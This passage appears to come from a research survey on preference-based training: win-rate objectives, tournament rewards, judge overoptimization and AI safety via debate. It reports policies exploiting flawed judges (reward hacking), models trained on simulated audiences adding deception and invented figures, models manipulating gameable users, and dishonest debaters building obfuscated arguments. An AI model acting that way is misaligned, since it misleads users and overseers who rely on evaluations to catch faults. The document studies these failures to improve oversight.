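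DPO fails the first test because it trains on a fixed set of recorded pairs. A change to the model can improve the loss by ranking those pairs better, yet lower the win rate by making bad outputs that the pairs don't include more likely. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) contains an example with three responses that have rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The data compared the first and third responses 50 times and each of the other pairs five times. After DPO, the policy produced the three responses 47%, 21% and 32% of the time. The best response had become the least likely, and the average reward had fallen below its starting level. The policy had only one adjustable parameter, so a large model would have more room to avoid the problem.

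Supervised fine-tuning on preferred outputs, which trains the model to imitate the winners, fails both tests. If both outputs in each pair come from the starting model, Zhang and Ranganath show that perfect imitation reaches a win rate against that model of

0.5 + 2 × (variance of the outputs' win rates),

with the variance averaged over prompts. A model whose outputs are all about equally good gains almost nothing, and in general imitation stops well short of the highest possible win rate.

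Win-rate objectives did less well in experiments. Zhang and Ranganath trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on many versions of the objective, some of which had access to the same judge that later evaluated the results. On the Anthropic data, even these versions ended with win rates between 35% and 68% against the starting model, so some training runs made the model worse. The final win rate tracked how well training had minimized the loss, but not the choice of objective, penalty weight or judge. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that RLHF is better than DPO in theory, and DPO better than imitation, but that the order is reversed for ease of training.

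The theoretical argument also takes the judge's preferences as given, so an objective that tracks win rate perfectly will reproduce every mistake the judge makes.

### Newer games

Work from 2025 and 2026 changes the opponent or the measure of success against it. Pásztor and colleagues have the players move in turn. A leader gives an output, and a follower sees it and tries to give a better one. The leader's best choice is the output that loses least often to its strongest rival. In the cycle above this is A, which loses to C 60% of the time, while B and C each lose to their strongest rival 70% of the time. The leader doesn't need to randomize, and the follower can revise an answer that a user rejects. If the three groups of judges are equally large, a user will see their favourite within three answers, whereas three independent draws from the Nash mixture would include it only 70% of the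 time.

In experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the leader tied with a Nash-MD model, and the judge preferred the follower's revision to the leader's answer 60.5% of the time.

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) replace the single opponent with a population, such as earlier versions of the policy, because they think training against one opponent at a time makes the policy oscillate and explore too narrowly. Chen and colleagues drop the KL penalty because it moves the solution away from the equilibrium of the original game. Their algorithm converges quickly, but only if some equilibrium gives every available output some probability, which rules out any case where one output loses to all the others. The penalty also keeps the policy near the reference, which matters when the judge is unreliable.

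Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, ask how much the equilibrium adds. They start from the reference policy and repeatedly compute the best reply to the previous policy, so the first step gives the fixed-opponent solution. They prove that if preferences are close to what a single score would produce, the second step captures most of the correction for cyclic preferences. They also call the Nash objective pessimistic, because it prepares the policy for the worst possible opponent, and doubt that this is always the right aim.

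Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object to training on an average win rate, because an output that 60% of people love and 40% find harmful can have the same win rate as one that everybody mildly likes. They replace the average with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, which in most of their experiments are the opponent's strongest replies. They tested models on safety data and counted a win only when the judge preferred the answer and a second model rated it less harmful than the opponent's. On the worst eighth of randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-sensitive model won 37.1% of the time, against 27.1% for the same method without risk sensitivity. This is encouraging but uncertain, because the reported spreads are about ten points either way. On prompts with the most severe safety violations, a milder setting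 of the risk measure did slightly worse than ordinary training.

### Win rates in the invented case

Suppose the judge in the invented case with four kinds of output always prefers the output with the higher proxy score and picks at random when the scores are equal. A poor output then wins half of its comparisons with other poor outputs and loses all others, so its win rate against the reference policy is 0.25. The win rate is 0.70 for an acceptable output, 0.945 for an excellent one and 0.995 for the exploit. With these win rates, the formulas give the following results.

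| Policy | Poor | Acceptable | Excellent | Exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50.0% | 40.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 3.22 |
| Imitating winners | 25.0% | 56.0% | 17.0% | 2.0% | 3.67 |
| Fixed opponent, τ = 0.5 | 26.5% | 52.1% | 19.1% | 2.3% | 3.49 |
| Fixed opponent, τ = 0.1 | 0.3% | 24.4% | 63.6% | 11.7% | 0.49 |
| Nash equilibrium, τ = 0.1 | 6.3% | 14.2% | 11.5% | 68.0% | −32.2 |

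Training a policy to beat a fixed reference policy helps when the optimization is mild but does harm when it is strong. The harm grows more slowly than it would if training maximized the proxy score. A win rate cannot exceed one, so the exploit's two-point lead in score over an excellent output shrinks to 0.05 in win rate. At τ = 0.1, the average proxy score is 7.48. A policy that reached the same average by maximizing the score under a KL penalty would produce the exploit 22.7% of the time, about twice as often as the policy trained on win rate, and its true value would be −6.1.

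But the lead never disappears. The formula multiplies the ratio of exploits to excellent outputs by e^(0.05/τ), which is 1.1 at τ = 0.5, 1.6 at τ = 0.1 and 148 at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.01, exploits outnumber excellent outputs by about 16 to 1.

An opponent that improves makes the problem much worse. Against the reference policy, which rarely gives anything excellent, excellent outputs win nearly as often as the exploit does. As the opponent gets better, excellent outputs more often face other excellent outputs and the exploit, so they win less often, while the exploit still never loses. At equilibrium, the exploit's lead in win rate over an excellent output has grown from 5 percentage points to 40. The same τ doesn't mean the same pressure in both contests, so it is fairer to compare policies with equal average proxy scores. The result is similar, since a fixed-opponent policy with the equilibrium's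 average proxy score would give the exploit less than 30% of the time.

Risk sensitivity towards the opponent doesn't help here either. If each output is judged only on the hardest quarter of its comparisons with the reference policy, the exploit wins 98% and an excellent output wins 78%, so the exploit's lead grows to 20 points. Horwitz and colleagues' framework can also apply the risk measure across annotators, which would help if some of them recognized the exploit.

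Imitating winners has the highest true value in the table, although its win rate is only 63.5%. No value of τ gives a higher one against the reference policy, where the peak is close to 3.49. The limit that makes imitation fail Zhang and Ranganath's tests also protects it when the judge is wrong.

### Beating a weak rival

The main objection to win rate is that an output can beat a weak rival without being acceptable. The exploit, with a win rate of 99.5%, is an extreme example. Munos and colleagues' summaries are a milder one. Two of their models had similar win rates against the starting model, 94.3% and 99.0%, yet the first lost to the second in 85% of direct comparisons. Playing against an adaptive opponent removes the weak rival but sets no minimum standard, so the players can reach an equilibrium in which both produce bad outputs.

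In Pásztor and colleagues' larger experiment, with a model of 8 billion parameters, a contest between outputs and a fixed standard ranked the leader and the follower in opposite orders. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares answers with those of a rival model, the follower's length-corrected win rate was 44.6% and the leader's was 35.0%. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions that a program can verify, the follower passed 61.9% of the time and the leader 71.7%. Training did not cause the IFEval gap, since the untrained model's score had already dropped from 67.5% to 59.9% when it was asked to revise an answer, perhaps because the prompt was longer. But a developer who looked only at win rates would have chosen the follower's answers, which broke more instructions.

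Supporters of win rate reply that people compare outputs more reliably than they score them. Koriyama and Liang write that comparisons are often easier to collect and more reliable than numerical scores, but they attribute the point to earlier alignment work and offer no measurements. Even if true, this answers only part of the objection. More reliable judgements contain less noise, but strong selection already tolerates independent, thin-tailed noise better than other kinds of error. The same exploit could still fool most people, who would then consistently prefer outputs that use it.

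Comparisons can also serve as a standard if the opponent is chosen for that purpose. Suppose the fixed opponent always gives an acceptable output from the invented case. A poor output then never wins, an acceptable one wins half the time, and excellent outputs and exploits both win every time. Because exploits no longer win more often than excellent outputs, even with τ close to zero, nine in ten outputs are excellent, one in ten is an exploit, and the average true value is 2.2. This is still below the reference policy's 3.22 but far above −50. The protection depends on the judge being equally certain that excellent outputs and exploits are better than the acceptable output. If the judge were even slightly more certain about exploits, strong enough optimization would favor them.

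## Training models in tournaments and before audiences

A policy trained on win rate needs outputs to compete against. In several recent methods, the policy competes with itself. It writes several outputs for the same prompt, a judge compares them, and each output's reward depends on its rank. Other researchers replace the judge with a simulated audience that picks the message it likes best. In both cases, the competing outputs improve as the policy does, so the judge or audience has to make finer distinctions.

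### How a ranking becomes a reward

Most of these methods build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples a group of outputs for one prompt, gives each a reward, and computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. For open-ended tasks such as travel planning, which have no answer key, the reward usually comes from a language model that scores each output separately.

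Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, argue that scoring each output separately stops working as the policy improves. Its outputs become more alike, and the judge puts nearly all of them in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. The judge also gives different scores when it scores the same output again. In an example from training, this random variation was about as large as the variation between outputs. Dividing by the scores' small standard deviation then magnifies the noise until it drives the training. Zhang and colleagues call this discriminative collapse.

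Their judge instead compares two outputs side by side, in both orders to cancel any preference for either position. A tournament of these comparisons ranks the N outputs from 0 (best) to N − 1, and each output's reward is 1 − rank/(N − 1). In a group of eight, the winner always gets an advantage of about 1.5 and the last output about −1.5, however much the outputs differ in quality.

Ranking the outputs preserves a small but real difference between them. But the winner gets the same reinforcement even when the judge is guessing or all eight outputs are bad, whereas eight identical scores would produce no update. Ranking does limit how much an exploit can gain in one step. If seven outputs have equal scores and an exploit scores higher, standard GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1.5 in the tournament. The exploit still becomes more common, but more slowly.

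### What tournaments gain

Comparing every pair in a group of eight outputs takes 28 comparisons, and the number grows with the square of the group size. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried designs that need fewer comparisons, training a model with 8 billion parameters on travel planning. Before reinforcement learning, the model's plans beat those of strong proprietary models 16.4% of the time, excluding ties.

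| Tournament | Comparisons for eight outputs | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Each output against one fixed "anchor" output | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (outputs with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Single elimination, seeded | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded design first compares every output with the anchor, which the model produces without random sampling, and uses the results to keep strong outputs from facing each other in the early rounds. It did almost as well as comparing every pair, with half as many comparisons.

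With groups of sixteen, the seeded tournament reached 41.8%. Training on separate scores barely helped, reaching 16.4% with GRPO and 17.2% with the related algorithm GSPO. On research reports, counting only valid answers, the tournament model won 64.3% of comparisons, while the two alternatives each won 25.2%. The tournament model produced a valid answer 99% of the time, compared with 17% and 21% for the alternatives. It also did better on writing benchmarks where judges gave scores instead of choosing winners, scoring 80.3 against 73.6 and 73.0.

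These gaps probably overstate the benefit of ranking. The tournament judge read the model's reasoning, tool use and final answer, but the judge that scored outputs separately read only the final answer. The evaluation of travel plans and research reports covered all three. One of the two models that evaluated these tasks had also judged the training tournaments. Human evaluators agreed with the automated verdicts 73.9% of the time.

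Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, ran a fairer comparison by keeping the judge, data and number of training steps the same and varying only how the judge's feedback became a reward. In their basic design, eight research reports enter a random knockout, and a report earns a point for each round it wins. The knockout repeats M times with new pairings, and each report's reward is its total points, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the group. One knockout needs seven calls to the judge, compared with eight to give each report one overall score and 28 to compare every pair. A second design puts reports in groups of four, and two from each group advance.

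The policy had 7 billion parameters and the judge 72 billion. The untrained policy scored 32.1 on Deep Research Bench, a set of long research tasks.

| Reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, best method | 42.8 | 50.7 |
| Every pair | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament, best setting | 52.3 | 55.1 |

Yang and colleagues report that their tournament beat the strongest baseline by 4.52 points, but that is its margin over comparing every pair. GDPO, the best method with separate scores, did slightly better than comparing every pair, so the tournament beat it by 4.38 points. The tournament figure is also the best of ten settings, each trained once. After two passes, four of the ten scored below GDPO. The basic design scored 53.0 with two repeats, 47.8 with three and 55.0 with four, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of repetition.

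Tournament training showed a smaller benefit in other checks. When a judge not used in training rescored models from the first pass, the four tournament models it evaluated scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for the model trained by comparing every pair and 33.5 for the best model trained on separate scores. On a medical benchmark, the best score was 52.5 for tournaments, 51.7 for comparing every pair and 50.6 for separate scores.

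### Telling good outputs apart

The case for tournaments depends on separate scores no longer distinguishing between good outputs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, also found that a fixed scorer's ratings bunched together later in training. But *RewardAnything* (2025) lists high variance, which gives a strong training signal, as an advantage of scoring outputs separately. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on pairs worked better than training on separate values for mathematical reasoning and speech quality, but had no consistent advantage in Atari games.

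Yang and colleagues' baselines suggest that part of the problem is how the scores are combined. GDPO and one version of GRPO both used a separate score for each criterion, but after two passes the former reached 50.7 and the latter only 41.2. Collapse therefore seems to be a real but avoidable risk of separate scoring.

The judge may be no harder to fool even where comparisons separate outputs better. Li and colleagues counted known patterns of reward hacking in the outputs of models trained for writing and role-play.

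| Reward | Hacking rate, writing | Hacking rate, role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Separate scores, fixed criteria (two methods) | 13.8% and 14.7% | 7.4% and 8.5% |
| Comparisons of pairs, adaptive criteria | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| Separate scores, revised during training | 6.5% | 5.3% |

In the writing task, the model showed less reward hacking when trained on comparisons between pairs of outputs than when trained on fixed criteria, but in role-play it showed slightly more. In both tasks, training on comparisons left the model worse than before training. Li and colleagues' method had the lowest rates of hacking. It scores outputs one at a time but changes the scoring whenever recent outputs reveal a flaw. In this trial, updating the reward mattered more than whether the reward was based on comparing outputs.

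A tournament also removes one warning sign, a falling average reward. Under ArenaRL's formula, the average in every group is exactly one half, whether the outputs are improving or getting worse. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that their reward curve cannot show whether training has converged, so they rely on an outside benchmark.

Larger groups also select exploits more often. In the invented case with four kinds of output, any exploit present wins, and a group of two contains one about 2% of the time, compared with about 15% for a group of sixteen. Zhang and colleagues saw only improvement as groups grew from two to sixteen, so either exploits were rare in their tasks or their evaluators did not notice them.

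### Selling, campaigning and posting

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what models learn when an audience judges their outputs. In the three tasks, a model writes a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign speech from the biography of a real candidate for the US Congress, or a social-media post from a news article. Each prompt tells the model to stay faithful to its source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

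The audience was 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini, with biographies taken from a dialogue dataset. The published examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The model wrote two messages for each source, and every character chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like.

El and Zou trained two open models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) trains the model to imitate the message that most of the audience chose, together with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback (TFB) does the same and also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two messages. In the table, the gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50%, in percentage points. The last two columns give the share of messages in which GPT-4o found harmful content, before and after training.

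| Task, model and method | Gain | Deception or disinformation | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen, RFT | 0.1 | 0.91% → 1.43% | – |
| Sales, Qwen, TFB | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% | – |
| Sales, Llama, RFT | 6.3 | 2.28% → 2.41% | – |
| Sales, Llama, TFB | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% | – |
| Election, Qwen, RFT | 2.4 | 5.70% → 6.97% | Populism 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Election, Qwen, TFB | 3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% | Populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
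| Election, Llama, RFT | 4.2 | 5.08% → 6.41% | Populism 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Election, Llama, TFB | 4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% | Populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen, RFT | 5.4 | 1.66% → 3.97% | Unsafe advice 1.60% → 1.69% |
| Social media, Qwen, TFB | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% | Unsafe advice 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama, RFT | 2.8 | 7.78% → 6.64% | Unsafe advice 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Social media, Llama, TFB | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% | Unsafe advice 0.98% → 1.37% |

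Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. One sales pitch added that a watch case was made of "silicone", which was not in its description. In one post, the death toll of a bombing changed from 78 to 80.

El and Zou summarize the results as 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing; 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism; and, on social media, 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. Only the social-media figures come from a single run. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales became 5.7% more deceptive, and the 14.0% increase in deception came from the one that gained 5.9 points. In the election task, the 4.9% gain came from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism came from a Qwen run that gained 2.4 points.

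The percentages are also relative increases on small numbers. The largest rise in deceptive sales pitches, 57%, was from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The automated check for disinformation flags any figure absent from the source, so it detects invented numbers but not false claims made in words.

The gains in persuasion are better supported. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales text in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the result with simulated customers. When El and Zou replaced the characters with short demographic profiles, the models again learned to win. On average, deceptive marketing rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe advice fell by 5.7%.

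### Competition or a poor audience

El and Zou attribute the harm to competition, but it may also have arisen because the simulated audience saw only the two messages and not the sources behind them. A customer could not know that the watch case wasn't silicone, so a false detail could attract buyers and never lose the seller a sale. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognize and punish invented information.

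Separating the two causes would take at least two more experiments, which El and Zou do not report. In one, the same audience would rate each message alone. In the other, an audience that had read the source would judge competing messages.

Other work suggests that an audience can produce such behaviour even without a competing seller or candidate. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes AI models trained on simulated users' feedback about conversations. Some users gave "gameable" feedback, meaning they rewarded responses that were bad for them. Even when such users were a very small minority, training could produce a model that manipulated them specifically.

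El and Zou's results also fit poorly with a simple tradeoff between honesty and success. Qwen's deceptive sales pitches increased most in the run where its sales hardly changed, and Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer invented figures.

The training method itself may have added some harm. Keeping the preferred one of two messages can at most double the share of any kind of message, even if the audience always chooses that kind. This selection could have raised the share of Qwen's posts with invented figures from 1.66% to at most about 3.3%, but the trained models reached 3.97% and 4.79%. Chance may explain part of the excess, since one percentage point is only about ten posts. Fine-tuning may also have made the model less careful in general. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would help show how much, but El and Zou do not report one.

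If the audience is the main problem, abandoning the contest would not be enough, because customers who cannot detect a false claim would also pass a pitch that contains it. Checking messages against the source could remove false ones before the audience chose among the rest.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Developers often choose a judge by measuring how frequently it picks the better output in a fixed set of pairs. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether judges that do well on this measure also train better policies. The researchers trained two kinds of generative reward model, a language model that reads two outputs and writes down which is better. "Answer-only" judges give a verdict immediately, while "thinking" judges write out their reasoning first.

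Raychev and colleagues trained a policy to write short fiction. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, labelled by which story had received more votes. They then used the gold judge to label more pairs of human-written stories, and trained smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those pairs. Finally, the policy repeatedly wrote two stories for a prompt, a small judge picked one, and DPO trained the policy to favour the chosen story.

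Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached the higher peak gold rating. The peaks differed by an average of 126 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which is equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the difference exceeded the uncertainty that Raychev and colleagues estimated.

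Accuracy was also a poor guide to which version of a single judge would train the better policy. A thinking judge that agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge that agreed 82.3% of the time.

In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained by a thinking judge of the same size reached a gold rating of 803 after 320 steps. By step 460, its gold rating had fallen to 501, while its rating from its own judge had risen from 1,808 to 1,971. A fall of 302 Elo points means the gold judge would prefer the earlier stories about 85% of the time. The size of the fall is uncertain, because ratings could change by 75 points or more between checkpoints ten steps apart. But this is the same overoptimization that Gao and colleagues found with numerical scores, even though this system did not use them.

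The invented case shows why accuracy can mislead. A judge that always prefers the higher proxy score is right about 97% of the time when two outputs drawn from the reference policy differ in value, but all its mistakes involve the exploit, the output that strong optimization selects. A judge that makes random mistakes on one pair in ten, but usually recognizes the exploit, would be less accurate on fixed pairs but much safer to optimize. Raychev and colleagues likewise note that the type of mistake matters as well as the number, but they did not measure which mistakes their judges made.

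More pressure sometimes helped. With an answer-only judge, weakening the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point raised the peak gold rating from below 400 to over 1,100. Policies also tended to be better when trained with larger answer-only judges, even when the judge was larger than the policy.

All these results depend on the gold judge, and human readers might well rate the stories less highly than it did. It agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but nobody checked it against human readers on the policies' stories. It is an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family as the smaller judges, so it may share the preferences of the answer-only judges among them. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different, much larger model to compare the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from policies trained with answer-only judges in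 42 of 80 cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. In one of these settings, 94% of the highly rated stories from answer-only training began with the same line.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the opposite ranking. Reasoning judges trained better policies, according to its gold judge, but their success depended on having learned from the gold judge's own reasoning. In both studies, the judges that worked better resembled the gold judge more closely, which may matter more than whether a judge reasons. The second study also found that, given enough training, an 8-billion-parameter policy learned to produce outputs that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. A strong judge's high rating is therefore weak evidence of quality once a policy has trained long enough against a similar judge.

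### The comparison nobody ran

Relative rewards can improve a policy when separate scores no longer distinguish its outputs, but they can also push it past the point where quality starts to decline. Neither finding shows how a search for an acceptable output would have performed under the same conditions. The two tournament studies compare ranking with separate scores, but the separate-score baselines are also contests, because GRPO subtracts the group's average from every score. An output that scores 7 gains if the others scored 6 and loses if they scored 8. Yang and colleagues gave every method a pass-or-fail reward for correct formatting, but not for quality.

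A proper test would keep the judge, prompts and policy the same but replace the tournament with an equal reward for every output that reached a set threshold. The two approaches should differ most late in training. If 90% of outputs pass, all eight in a group will pass about 43% of the time, and GRPO will then make no change, whereas a tournament will still reinforce a winner. In the run that fell from 803 to 501, a threshold might have weakened the pressure before the decline began, or it might have made no difference if the stories that misled the judge were already common among those that passed.

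## Debate as a contest between arguments

Debate lets each rival point out faults in the other's output, which the judge of a tournament has to find without help. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

### How a debate works

Two AI agents, usually copies of one model, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), and training rewards each agent for winning. The agents normally defend opposing answers, but they may agree, so neither has to lie. After training, the developer can use the opening answer without running the debate.

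The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent that lies loses the debate, and both agents should be honest at a Nash equilibrium.

A debate about prime numbers shows how one small step can settle a large question. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are below 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She must then say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where her count is wrong.

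| Range | Alice's count | How she divides it | Part that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up and that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but every division would still have left a false count in one of the halves. If she had said six, Bob would have had no false count to dispute. For the numbers below a million, the same debate takes about 20 divisions and one check at the end.

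Irving and his colleagues describe the power of debate through complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the judge with a fast algorithm H, whose running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can answer the questions in the class P. If an agent proposes a solution x and H only checks it, as a person might check a completed sudoku, the class grows to NP. With a critic, the answer to question q is yes if

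some x exists such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) accepts.

Each further turn adds another "some" or "every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

This result assumes that both agents play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge is right about the final step. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know the correct count for every range, which takes a great deal of computation when the numbers are large. Human judges may also reject a true statement because it conflicts with what they already believe. Irving and his colleagues therefore offer the theory as an analogy and rely on experiments to test whether debate works.

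"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge that could not see the rest of the image. The judge alone identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the debating agents chose the six pixels, it sided with the honest agent 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance. The experiment did not include a single agent choosing all the pixels, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the rivalry.

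### A rival with a reason to find faults

More optimization pressure in best-of-N or a tournament changes the outputs without giving the judge any new help in telling them apart, whereas in debate it should also produce better criticism for the judge to use.

In the invented case with four kinds of output, the exploit scores 10 and an excellent output scores 8. Suppose a critic reads each output before the judge does and exposes an exploit with probability c, which reduces its score to zero. The exploit's average score is then 10(1 − c). Once c exceeds 0.2, a policy that maximizes the average score produces excellent outputs instead of exploits, even if the critic would miss almost 80% of exploits. The policy's true value then rises from −50 to 8.

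But a zero-sum game also rewards the critic for discrediting good outputs. If the critic succeeds with probability f, an excellent output scores 8(1 − f) on average, and exploits score lower than that only if the critic exposes them with a probability above 0.2 + 0.8f, which is 60% when f is one half. Debate therefore helps only if true criticism persuades the judge sufficiently more often than false criticism. If there are many different exploits, the policy will also tend towards those the critic most often misses.

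### Arguments too large to check

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe tests of debate with human debaters and judges, including debates about physics problems. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Cross-examination prevents this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which does not know how the debate continued. Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

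One example uses a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that exactly one of these ten statements is false but cannot say which, because no known method finds the factors of such numbers in a reasonable time. A random guess is right one time in ten, and guesses in three rounds of ten ranges each are all right one time in a thousand.

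Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge could learn that finding factors is unusually hard. They worry more about ordinary arguments. To build an obfuscated one, a dishonest debater repeatedly chooses a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. To a judge, the result looks much like a long honest argument, because in both cases one debater says that every step is very probably sound, and the other says that there must be a flaw but cannot point to it.

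They conclude that judges can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its faults. The argument must be either short or robust enough that only many faults could overturn it. Human experts are often justifiably confident in conclusions they could not support with such an argument.

This problem did not appear in the original theory because it assumed that the honest debater had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. However, a debater must write out the complete argument in a form that people could check, which loses the main advantage of following a single disputed line.

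### Probabilities instead of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single line of argument but changes the critic's job. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Alice earns a reward when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and a larger error earns her more. She also earns an initial reward that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

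If Alice uses the factoring trick and neither side can find the flaw, Bob can win by saying that her overall claim is almost certainly false and that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor. These estimates are consistent because exactly one range contains a factor. Alice gets almost nothing from the initial reward, and she cannot gain by picking a range because she has no better estimate than 90%.

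Brown-Cohen and his colleagues prove that for every Alice there is a Bob whose probabilities she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. Their bound on Bob's extra computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each round can have only a few. The proof constructs Bob using a procedure that needs access to the right answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that ordinary training would find him.

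The new rules make things harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can defeat a correct argument by expressing slight doubt about many subclaims. The theorem therefore requires her argument to be ρ-stable, which means that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of all studies found that a drug works. A critic would have to overturn a quarter of these favourable studies to reverse the majority, so the claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to certainty that one of them is wrong.

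With d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice who has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. For three levels, this is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/100,000,000 when ρ is 100. Training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, which is 64 when ρ is 4 and a million when ρ is 100. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues consider this a loss of usefulness rather than safety, and suggest using machine-checked proofs for claims that depend on exact reasoning.

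The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem, which came from an earlier definition of stability. Under the corrected theorem, Alice answers correctly at equilibrium with a probability above 1 − 5ε, provided that she can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, guaranteeing 95% accuracy means each condition can fail on at most one question in 25,600. The theorem may be pessimistic, but as it stands it covers only fields where good arguments are almost always available.

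### Does better debating help the judge?

Experiments on debate have measured the accuracy of the judge's verdicts and the accuracy of a trained debater's answers. Most early work measured the judge's accuracy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the uneven results of that work. In the first studies with human debaters, one or two rounds of debate about a long text did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues (2024) had positive results when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Another team led by Kenton (2024) had more mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

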